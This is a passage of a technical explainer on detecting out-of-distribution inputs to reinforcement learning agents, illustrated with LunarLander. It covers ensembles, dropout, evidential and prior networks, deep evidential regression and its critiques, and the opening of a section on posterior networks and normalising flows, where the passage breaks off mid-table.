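# Evidential and posterior-network detection of out-of-distribution inputs to reinforcement learning agents

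## What it means for an agent to meet an unfamiliar input

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Engineers usually train the agent in a simulator, freeze it, and then deploy it in a less controlled setting. The frozen agent will choose an action for any input, and the choice looks the same whether the situation resembles thousands of training episodes or none. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an observation, or a transition between states, that the process generating the agent's training data would be very unlikely to produce. OOD detection is the attempt to identify such inputs while the agent is running, so that a person or a simpler controller can take over in time. To do this, evidential networks and posterior networks, two related families of neural network,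 estimate how much training evidence supports each prediction.

### The agent and its Q-values

LunarLander, a small simulation in the open-source library Gymnasium, contains every part of the problem. The agent steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation gives the state as eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity, and two flags that record whether each leg touches the ground. At each step the agent picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left orientation engine, the main engine or the right orientation engine. The simulator then produces the next state and a reward. Approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright raise the reward, while each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points. The final step adds 100 points if the spacecraft comes to rest and subtracts 100 if it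 crashes. An episode that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution.

A transition consists of a state, the action the agent takes there and the next state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and many agents derive it from Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is often 0.99.

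Q-learning estimates these values from the agent's own transitions. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent forms a temporal-difference (TD) target,

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and shifts its old estimate of Q(s, a) some way towards it. Suppose the lander fires its main engine, receives a reward of 2, and arrives in a state whose best action it values at 100. The TD target is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101. If the old estimate was 90, training pushes it up. The target itself contains an estimate, so errors in one state's Q-values leak into the states that lead there.

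A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network. For LunarLander, the network takes eight numbers as input and outputs four Q-values, one per action, and the policy picks the action with the largest. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the agent updates the network on random samples of past experience and occasionally takes a random action to explore. This process doesn't record how much experience a given Q-value is based on. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary DQN outputs a single number per action, with no estimate of its uncertainty. If the lander is upside down a little above the ground, the network still returns four Q-values, just as it does for a routine descent.

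### Four ways for a deployment to go wrong

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares detectors by injecting three kinds of fault into LunarLander flights. Sensor faults corrupt the observation. The lander is where it should be, but its tilt reading may be noisy, drop to zero, or arrive ten steps late. Engine faults stop the agent's commands from being carried out. A stuck actuator, for example, might fire the left engine again when the agent commands the main one. The physics may also change, with gravity weaker than in training or a heavier payload that makes the craft respond sluggishly.

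An input can be unfamiliar even when nothing is broken. A competent landing agent comes down upright from the top centre, episode after episode, and has never been low, far to the right and badly tilted. An unlucky initial push could put it in that valid state, where its Q-values would be guesswork.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such cases by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

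p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

Here o is the observation, which may differ from the true state s. Sensor faults change p(o | s), engine faults change p(a | s, o), and altered physics changes p(s′ | s, a). The factor p(s) describes where episodes begin. The last factor generates the reward, and Charpentier and colleagues leave reward changes out of their tests because a frozen agent no longer uses the reward. No factor corresponds to unvisited states, which Wibowo and colleagues treat as a gap in coverage rather than a distributional shift because no mechanism has changed. This distinction matters less for someone building an alarm, because the agent is equally short of experience in both cases. Reinforcement learning researchers still disagree about what counts as OOD, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025)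 lists this among the field's difficulties.

The categories are also hard to separate in practice. In Mittag and colleagues' stuck-actuator test, the flight log records the commanded action, not the one the engine executed. A stuck engine therefore looks like a change in the lander's physics to a detector that uses the log.

### Strange states and strange transitions

Suppose the lander is falling at a moderate speed, fires its main engine for several steps, and ends up falling faster. The agent passed through both speeds on every training flight, but the combination is wrong because the engine should have slowed the fall. A detector that examines one state at a time would miss this.

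A detector that checks each observation separately misses delayed observations for the same reason. Each late reading describes a state that the lander occupied a moment earlier, so it falls within the training data. To notice the delay, a detector has to compare the reading with the recent past or with the action just taken. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore analyzes the whole transition (s, a, s′). It also describes the converse gap, in which a detector that checks only transitions misses unfamiliar states because every transition there remains predictable.

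A shift can even leave the distribution of observations unchanged until the agent acts. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored, so it still observes "left" 70 per cent of the time. The change becomes detectable only when the agent moves and the camera image moves the wrong way.

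Unlike an image classifier, whose answer to one picture has no influence on the next, an agent helps determine its next state through its actions, so a single fault can lead to more unfamiliar inputs. With the left engine stuck, the lander begins to rotate. The first few angles are common in training, but eventually the tilt exceeds anything seen there, the Q-values become unreliable, and poor actions make the tilt worse. A detector of unfamiliar states may therefore catch an engine fault, but only once the fault has produced such states. In the LunarLander tests of Mittag and colleagues, a plain density estimate over states ranked stuck-actuator faults better than any of the seven other detectors.

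### Randomness and lack of data

Uncertainty about an outcome can come from the environment or from the agent's limited experience, and only the second kind is a reason to flag an input as out-of-distribution.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data does not remove it. LunarLander has an optional wind whose pattern starts from a random offset in each episode, and the eight state variables do not include it. When an agent trains with the wind on, the same state and action lead to different next states. The agent could estimate that spread more exactly from a million more flights, but they would not narrow it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data should reduce it. The agent's uncertainty about the low, tilted lander on the far right is epistemic, because a few hundred practice flights through that region would settle the value of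 firing each engine there.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the agent measures. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra input features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as a wind gauge would for the lander. The division also depends on training history. If the wind was off in training and on at deployment, the gusts would be a change in dynamics, and an alarm would be correct. The terms became popular in machine learning after a handful of papers in 2016 and 2017, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how the field uses them. The distinction still matters in practice, because a detector that treats noise as a lack of knowledge will raise an alarm on every windy flight, including those for which the agent has trained thoroughly.

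### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector assigns each input an OOD score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. The system flags every input that scores at or above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags.

Take four familiar states with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four unfamiliar ones with scores 4, 5, 7 and 8.

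| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 6.5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AUROC, the area under the curve that these pairs of rates trace out, summarises all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Here, the unfamiliar state scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairings. In the other two, the familiar state with score 6 scores higher than the unfamiliar states with scores 4 and 5. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

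AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't help in choosing a threshold, which is a separate problem. Benchmarks often also report the false-positive rate at a 95 per cent true-positive rate, which is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. False alarms add up quickly for an agent, and even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces about five over a 500-step landing.

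### Disagreement among several predictors

The older way to obtain an OOD score is to give several predictors the same input and measure how much their outputs differ. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Training makes their outputs similar where data is plentiful, but elsewhere the outputs depend largely on those starting weights. Suppose five networks estimate the value of firing the main engine as 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 in one state, and as −5, 40, 95, 160 and 210 in another. Both averages are 100, but the standard deviation is about 1.4 in the first state and 78 in the second.

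Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with one network. It runs the input through the network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as the score. Bootstrap heads are a compromise in which several output layers share one network body, and each learns from its own random portion of the data.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared dropout with bootstrap heads inside a Q-learning agent. The agent had to cross a grid of 12 by 4 cells, from a random start in the left half, past a wall, to a random goal in the right half. The test swapped the start and goal sides. The rules of movement stayed the same, but the agent faced combinations of position and goal it had never met. With ten bootstrap heads, uncertainty was higher on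 the swapped grid than on the original throughout 10,000 training episodes, and uncertainty on the original grid fell as training went on. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose with more training, and at some stages it was higher on the familiar grid than on the unfamiliar one.

In the follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used LunarLander and added the landing pad's position to the state. They trained the agent with pads in the upper left, then shifted the pads in five stages towards the lower right. Their alarm threshold was the average uncertainty on training data plus one standard deviation. They report F1, the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct. On the most distant pads, the best bootstrap version, which adds the output of a fixed random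 network to each head, reached 0.903, while dropout stayed between 0.280 and 0.484. With bootstrap heads, returns also tended to fall as uncertainty rose, a useful property for a warning.

Scores on the mildest shifts warrant some caution. Training pads had horizontal positions from 2 to 5 and the first shifted set from 3 to 6, yet every state from the shifted set counted as unfamiliar. A detector could correctly treat a pad between 3 and 5 as familiar and be marked wrong. Both studies also used only deterministic environments, so neither tested whether the score separates lack of data from noise.

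Ensembles do not always perform best, either. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two small control tasks after training. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its usual length. On Pendulum, where the agent chooses from a continuous range of torques, the ensemble reached at most 0.619, while dropout reached 0.727. These are each method's best figures across many altered versions of the task, so typical performance was lower.

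Measuring disagreement also takes a lot of computation. Charpentier and colleagues used 80 networks for their ensemble and 80 passes for dropout, and a controller has to repeat that work at every decision. Nor is a finite set of networks guaranteed to disagree about an extreme input, since they may all extrapolate in the same direction. These weaknesses make a method that needs only one forward pass appealing. Instead of sampling many predictions, a single-pass network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions, and a formula gives the distribution's spread.

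### Counting evidence with a coin

The simplest distribution of this kind describes a coin of unknown bias. Suppose that, before any toss, every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This flat prior is equivalent to two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail. Bayesian updating adds the counts of real heads and tails to the imaginary ones. The distribution is a beta distribution both before and after updating, and a prior that keeps its form in this way is called a conjugate prior.

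Ten tosses with seven heads bring the totals to eight heads and four tails, and the estimated probability of heads to 8/12. The same result comes from a weighted average,

(n₀ · prior guess + n · observed frequency) / (n₀ + n) = (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.7) / 12 ≈ 0.667,

where n₀ is the weight of the prior and n is the evidence.

| Real tosses | Heads | Estimated probability of heads | Standard deviation of that estimate |
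|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.014 |

One head in one toss and seven in ten lead to the same estimate, but the second rests on more evidence, which only the standard deviation reflects. The standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty and shrinks towards zero as tosses accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty remains, because a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time is about as hard to predict on the thousandth toss as on the tenth. When n is zero, the estimate is just the prior guess, with its wide spread, and a detector ought to treat an input unlike anything in training the same way.

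For a coin, n is the number of flips observed. A lander's state has six continuous coordinates and will almost never occur twice, so counting visits to each state doesn't work. The network instead has to produce a pseudo-count, the number of imaginary observations behind its prediction at a given input. The detector's reliability depends on how that pseudo-count is produced.

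## Networks that output their own evidence

The most direct way to obtain a pseudo-count is to train a network to output one. A direct evidential network has the same layers as an ordinary predictor, except that its final layer outputs the amount of evidence for each possible answer. Since 2022, several theoretical papers have disputed whether these amounts behave like counts.

### Evidence for each class

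An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax function, which exponentiates the raw output for each class and divides each result by their total, so that the class probabilities sum to 1. Adding 5 to every raw output leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they don't reflect the overall amount of support. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, demonstrated the problem by rotating an image of a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it with high probability as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees.

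Their alternative extends the coin calculation to several classes. The Dirichlet distribution is the conjugate prior over the probabilities of a set of classes, and with two classes it is the beta distribution. It has one parameter αₖ per class, which works like a running count. For K classes, the calculation has four steps:

1. The network produces a number eₖ for each class, and a ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. These numbers are the evidence.
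2. Each Dirichlet parameter is αₖ = eₖ + 1. The added 1s form a flat prior, like the imaginary head and tail.
3. The estimated probability of class k is pₖ = αₖ / S, where S is the sum of all K parameters.
4. The vacuity is K / S. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a network predicts from the lander's state whether a flight will end in a landing, a crash or a drift off the screen.

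| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Estimated probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 1, 1) | (19, 2, 2) | 0.826, 0.087, 0.087 | 3/23 ≈ 0.13 |
| (20, 20, 20) | (21, 21, 21) | 0.333 each | 3/63 ≈ 0.05 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 each | 3/3 = 1 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities. When each outcome has evidence of 20, the flight is unpredictable because similar flights have ended in all three ways, whereas with no evidence the network has no basis for a prediction. Only the vacuity distinguishes the two cases, which makes it a natural OOD score.

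These formulas come from subjective logic, an extension of probability in which an opinion can include a share of "I don't know". The belief in class k is eₖ / S, and the beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1. For the first row, 18/23 + 1/23 + 1/23 + 3/23 = 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, so the evidence a network outputs also determines a full opinion.

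The training data contain a class label for each input but no correct value for the evidence. Sensoy and colleagues therefore imagine drawing class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and take the expected squared difference from the label. With yₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the loss is

Σ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1).

The first sum is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance around it. If the flight ends in a landing, the loss is 0.045 + 0.013 = 0.058 with evidence of (18, 1, 1) and 0.667 + 0.167 = 0.833 with no evidence. Training therefore increases the evidence for correct answers.

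A regulariser, an extra term in the loss, pushes down the evidence for wrong answers. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the network's Dirichlet distribution and the flat one. Before computing it, Sensoy and colleagues reset the true class's parameter to 1, so (19, 2, 2) becomes (1, 2, 2) and the penalty is about 0.32. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, giving the network time to learn difficult examples before the penalty flattens its output. Because of the reset, evidence for the true class is not penalised. Raising that evidence from 18 to 18,000 would leave the penalty at 0.32 and reduce the rest of the loss.

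The experiments used images. One network learned handwritten digits and was then tested on letters, while another learned five of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and was tested on the other five. In both tests, the evidential network's probabilities for unfamiliar images were closer to equal than those of dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on the digits was 99.3 per cent, against 99.4 for an ordinary network. For a fair comparison, all the methods were scored by the entropy of their class probabilities, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. However, entropy is the same for evidence of (20, 20, 20) and (0, 0, 0), so these comparisons do not test whether vacuity can distinguish evenly divided evidence from no evidence.

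### Training on chosen unfamiliar data

The loss above uses only familiar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), published the same year, added unfamiliar ones. A Prior Network also outputs Dirichlet parameters, but it trains on two datasets with different targets. For a familiar input, the target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution centred on the correct class, with a total S that the designer chooses. For an input from the OOD dataset, the target is the flat Dirichlet distribution, with every parameter equal to 1. The loss is the sum of the KL divergences from these targets.

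Malinin and Gales also explain why an ordinary classifier can't supply the evidence. Its softmax probabilities are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the classifier's exponentiated outputs. Parameters of (19, 2, 2) and (190, 20, 20) have the same mean, so standard training determines the ratios between parameters but not their sum, S.

The OOD training data is hard to choose. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) suggests CIFAR-100, because the two datasets have no classes in common. Control tasks seldom have a related dataset like this available. Someone training a Prior Network for the lander would have to simulate stuck engines, altered gravity and unusual starting positions, and would still not know how the network would respond to a fault they had not simulated.

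Researchers use the names in this field loosely. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) divides the methods into prior networks and posterior networks, but Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, doubt that this is the most useful division. The survey's posterior group includes Belief Matching, whose output layer produces the evidence directly, as well as PostNet and NatPN, which derive evidence from a density fitted to the network's latent space. In the narrower sense, only the density-based methods are posterior networks. Shen and colleagues call all of these methods, including Prior Networks, "evidential deep learning". In their image tests, training on OOD data brought no clear advantage over Belief Matching, and the benefit of OOD training depended on the network's architecture.

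### Evidence for a number

Q-values and the coordinates of a next state are numbers rather than classes, so most uses in control need a regression method. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that each target y comes from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and an unknown variance σ². The conjugate prior over this pair is the normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution:

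σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β), and μ ~ normal(m, σ²/ν).

The network has four outputs for each target. The first, m, is the predicted value. The second, ν, is the number of imaginary observations behind that value, and α plays a similar part for the variance. The last, β, sets the scale of the noise. A smooth function with positive output keeps ν and β above 0 and α above 1. Three short formulas then give the results:

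- prediction: m
- aleatoric variance: β / (α − 1)
- epistemic variance: β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of a sample mean is the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements. If the aleatoric variance is 1 and ν is 10, the epistemic variance is 0.1.

During training the network receives y but never μ or σ². Averaging over all their possible values gives the probability of y itself, which follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its centre is m, its squared scale is β(1 + ν) / (να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom, a number that controls how heavy the tails are. The main term of the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Amini and colleagues add an evidence regulariser,

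λ · |y − m| · (2ν + α),

which penalises large evidence in proportion to the error of the prediction. They could not reuse the classification penalty because the KL divergence from an NIG distribution with zero evidence is undefined. The weight λ needs tuning, since a value of 0 leads to overconfidence and a large value inflates the uncertainty.

On nine tabular datasets, the method matched or beat five-pass dropout and a five-network ensemble in the likelihood it assigned to test data. It took roughly 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with about 3 for the alternatives. These tests used familiar data. In a small synthetic test of extrapolation, a network was trained on noisy values of x³ for x between −4 and 4, and its epistemic variance grew outside that range, as it should.

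### Why the likelihood cannot fix the evidence

The NIG distribution has four parameters and the Student-t distribution only three. Different amounts of evidence can therefore lead to exactly the same probabilities for the data. With α = 6 and any fixed m, two settings show the problem:

| ν | β | Squared scale | Degrees of freedom | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
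| 10 | 5 | 0.917 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.917 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The total variance is 1.1 in both rows, and only the split differs. More generally, setting β = 5.5ν / (1 + ν) keeps the Student-t distribution the same for every ν, while the epistemic variance is 1.1 / (1 + ν). The likelihood is therefore the same for all of these settings, however much training data there is.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) pointed out this defect and showed that the regulariser does not fix it. For the settings in the table, 2ν + α is 26 and 8, so the setting with less evidence gets a smaller penalty unless the prediction is exact. As ν approaches 0 along this path, the likelihood stays the same and the penalty keeps falling. If training reached that limit, the network would attribute all 1.1 of the variance to lack of data,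 even at an input it had been trained on thousands of times.

In practice, training stops well short of this, and the results can look sensible. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 noisy values of x³ and, like Amini and colleagues, found high epistemic variance outside the training range. They attribute this to the regulariser, which pushes ν down in proportion to the current error. ν falls further where the network fits the data slowly, and most of the drop occurs in the first few passes through the data. So ν reflects how quickly the network learned a region, which may correlate with the amount of data there but isn't a count of it. The aleatoric estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3.

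Uneven noise causes a different problem. In another synthetic test, Meinert and colleagues made the noise variance 100 times larger on one side of a narrow pulse than on the other. Errors were larger on the noisy side, so the regulariser removed more evidence there and made the epistemic estimate lopsided. Dividing the error by the width of the Student-t distribution made the estimate roughly symmetrical again. For the lander, the original regulariser could lower the evidence in a gusty region even if the agent had visited it as often as a calm one. This would cause a false alarm that separating the two kinds of uncertainty should prevent.

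Meinert and colleagues also repeated an image test from the original work, in which a network estimates depth from photographs of rooms and then receives street scenes. The evidential estimate of epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as the Student-t width. An ordinary network that predicted only a mean and a variance could also separate the rooms from the streets by its standard deviation. Longer training improved that separation but made the standard deviation a less accurate measure of noise. Good OOD detection is therefore weak evidence that the four outputs mean what their formulas suggest. They call the method a useful heuristic and acknowledge that their own modifications do not solve the underlying problem.

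### Learning uncertainty from labels

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the problem extends beyond the choice of regression loss. A network can learn class probabilities from labels because suitable losses are lowest, on average, at the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty has no true value of this kind because it describes the learner's state of knowledge, and no training example is labelled with the correct uncertainty.

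In the coin example, many evidential losses average an ordinary prediction loss over a distribution of possible biases. When the ordinary loss is convex, as squared error and log-loss are, spreading the distribution out can only increase the average. The minimum therefore places all the weight on 0.7, whether the coin landed heads seven times in ten or 700 times in 1,000. Minimising the loss gives a standard deviation of 0 in both cases, whereas Bayesian updating gave 0.131 and 0.014.

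A regulariser that pulls the distribution towards a flat prior prevents this collapse, but its influence never fades as the data grows. The evidential losses apply the penalty to every training example, so its total grows with the data, whereas Bayesian updating counts the prior only once and a thousand tosses overwhelm it. The spread of the distribution therefore depends on the penalty's weight λ.

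Shen and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs with which Bengs and colleagues supported this argument. The proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero, when it is minus infinity. With the right value, any positive λ rules out complete collapse. Their own analysis gives the exact optimum for a large class of losses, under the assumption of unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network:

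αₖ(x) = 1 + p(k | x) / λ,

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k at input x. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training then pushes the parameters towards (71, 21, 11), a total evidence of 100. The same target applies whether the training set contains a thousand examples like this one or a million. The supposed count is simply 1/λ.

When Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers on more examples, accuracy rose but the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although the randomness in the data did not. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.1 and 0.0001, smaller values generally gave a higher AUROC on unfamiliar images. They interpret these networks as learning a score that is high for familiar inputs and low otherwise, much like energy-based models, an older group of OOD detectors.

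This is stronger support than the coin simulation in the earlier paper, where Bengs and colleagues report the remaining uncertainty on a scale from 0 (a single value) to about 10 (a flat distribution). The uncertainty is 8.19 both for 100 tosses with λ = 1 and for 1,000 tosses with λ = 10. For a fixed λ of this size, it falls steadily as tosses accumulate. That pattern fits a penalty applied once to the whole sample, as in Bayesian updating, whereas the argument concerns a penalty applied to every toss.

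Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty of evidential networks with the variation among ordinary networks retrained on fresh datasets of the same size, which they treated as the correct spread. They measured that variation by retraining an ordinary network 100 times on a simulated classification task with a single input between 0 and 0.5. Without a regulariser, one type of evidential network was almost certain of its probabilities at every sample size. With a regulariser, its uncertainty was wider but still far from the benchmark, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no data. None of the six regularisation strengths (λ) they tried fixed this.

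Another type of loss, used in deep evidential regression, scores only the average of the predictions. For a classifier, this leaves the total evidence as undetermined as in a softmax network. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the initial weights, the evidence varied widely between runs. Adding a regulariser reduced the variation substantially. Their theorem about regularised losses proves only that some value of λ fails at some input, so a well-chosen value might still work.

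Much of this criticism extends to posterior networks. Bengs and colleagues discuss PostNet's loss, Jürgens and colleagues include PostNet and NatPN among the methods they analyse, and Shen and colleagues tested both on images. However, the underlying density limits which evidence values a posterior network can reach, so the optimum of 1/λ at every familiar input may not be attainable. The simulation by Jürgens and colleagues had no density model, so it did not test this difference. The algebraic defect in deep evidential regression does not carry over to NatPN, because NatPN averages the log-likelihood over the NIG distribution instead of taking the logarithm of the average, and its loss therefore depends on ν.

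### Replies from 2024 to 2026

Some of this may not matter for an alarm. Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection needs only a ranking of inputs, and Meinert and colleagues add that the exact uncertainty value is less important when the response to high uncertainty is to hand control to a person. A network that assigns evidence of 100 to familiar states and 3 to unfamiliar ones is useful even if neither number is a count of observations. But an engineer then can't set the threshold at, say, ten observations and expect it to mean the same thing after retraining with a different λ.

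Most recent work tries to improve the ranking or the training. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) simplifies the loss and lets the designer adjust the weight of the prior, which is the 1 in eₖ + 1, according to a summary in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026). For evidence of (18, 1, 1), lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 raises the landing probability from 0.826 to 0.892. This changes how the network converts evidence into probabilities, but it doesn't tie the evidence to the amount of data.

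The 2018 regulariser does not penalise evidence for the true class. Tang and colleagues argue that training therefore inflates the network's internal values until even random noise produces a large output. Their variational objective penalises the evidence for every class. For (18, 1, 1), this raises the penalty from 0.32 to about 2.48 before weighting, and the penalty keeps growing as the 18 increases. They also replace the final layer with one that compares the direction of the input's latent vector with a learned direction for each class, which limits how large the evidence can get. They report better OOD detection than earlier evidential methods on image and medical datasets.

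This addresses runaway evidence, but the new objective is a squared error plus a KL penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution. Shen and colleagues had already analysed that combination, and its optimum does not depend on the number of training examples. The ceiling doesn't either, because it comes from two learned constants in the final layer. So the method improves detection without answering the main objection. It is also unclear how much such refinements add in general. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in image results among Belief Matching, the 2018 method, and a later variant of the 2018 method that reweights the loss using Fisher information, a measure of how informative the evidence is.

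Evidential networks can also stop learning from some training examples. If a ReLU output layer assigns zero evidence to every class, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that example. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) shows that gradients also fade near zero evidence with the other common output functions. In one of its examples, an evidential network reached only about 36 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below an ordinary classifier. The paper proposes new output functions and a regulariser that increases the evidence for the correct class. Pandey and colleagues describe their work as independent of the debate over what evidential uncertainty means. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies a similar region of high uncertainty in regression, where gradients shrink to zero, and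 adds a term to restore them.

The remedy from Shen and colleagues does answer the objection. It trains many ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then trains a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. As the dataset grows, the ordinary networks agree more closely on familiar inputs, so the single network's uncertainty shrinks. In image tests, this method and an older one that copies an ensemble achieved a higher average AUROC than the standard evidential methods, particularly on CIFAR-100. Each decision still takes one forward pass, but training now includes the computation for an ensemble, which removes part of the original appeal.

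Even this method fits its evidence only at training inputs, which is a serious limitation for an agent. Prior Networks and some other evidential methods also train on unfamiliar data. The classification loss of Sensoy and colleagues and the regression loss of Amini and colleagues use only familiar inputs, so neither determines the evidence in states the agent never visited. The evidence there depends on how the network extrapolates, as Shen and colleagues note in explaining why PostNet introduced a density. Suppose that, beyond the training data, the evidence for one class follows max(0, 3x), where x is the lander's distance from the pad. The evidence is 3 at a distance of 1 and 300 at a distance of 100, so the vacuity is lowest far from any state the agent has visited.

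## How a posterior network turns density into evidence

Posterior networks limit how much evidence is assigned to states the agent never visited. An encoder network turns each input into a short vector, a point in the latent space. A second component estimates how densely the training data fill the space around that point, and the evidence is this density multiplied by a constant. A probability density must integrate to 1 over the whole space, so the network can't assign high evidence everywhere.

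### Densities from stretched space

The density usually comes from a normalising flow, an invertible learned map that turns a simple distribution into a complex one and gives an exact density at every point. Take a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which has a density of 1 on that interval. The map x = 2u stretches the interval to twice its length. The total probability is still 1, so the density of x is only ½. The general rule is the change-of-variables formula:

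p(x) = p(u) / |dx/du|.

In several dimensions, the determinant of the map's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, replaces dx/du. The determinant's absolute value is the factor by which the map scales a tiny volume around u. As Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, the probability inside that volume stays the same, so expansion lowers the density and contraction raises it. A flow chains several simple maps and multiplies their scale factors. Training a flow on its own usually means adjusting the maps to maximize the density at the training points.

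The main posterior networks use radial flows, which Rezende and Mohamed (2015) describe in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*. A radial flow expands or compresses space around a centre z₀:

g(z) = z + b(z − z₀) / (a + r),

where r is the distance from z to the centre, and training sets a, b and z₀. A positive b pushes points outwards, but never by more than b, so the map hardly distorts distant regions. The determinant is also cheap to compute, with a cost that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

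To score a latent point z, the network runs the flow in the direction that maps back to a standard normal distribution. It then multiplies the normal density at g(z) by the stretch factor, whereas the formula above divides by it. In one dimension, with the centre at 0 and a = b = 1, the stretch factor is 1 + 1/(1 + r)². A point at distance 1 moves to 1.5, where the normal density is 0.130. The stretch factor is 1.25, so the point's density is 0.130 × 1.25 ≈ 0.162.

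| Distance from centre | Normal density without the flow | Stretch factor | Density with the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 2.00 | 0.798 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1.25 | 0.162 |
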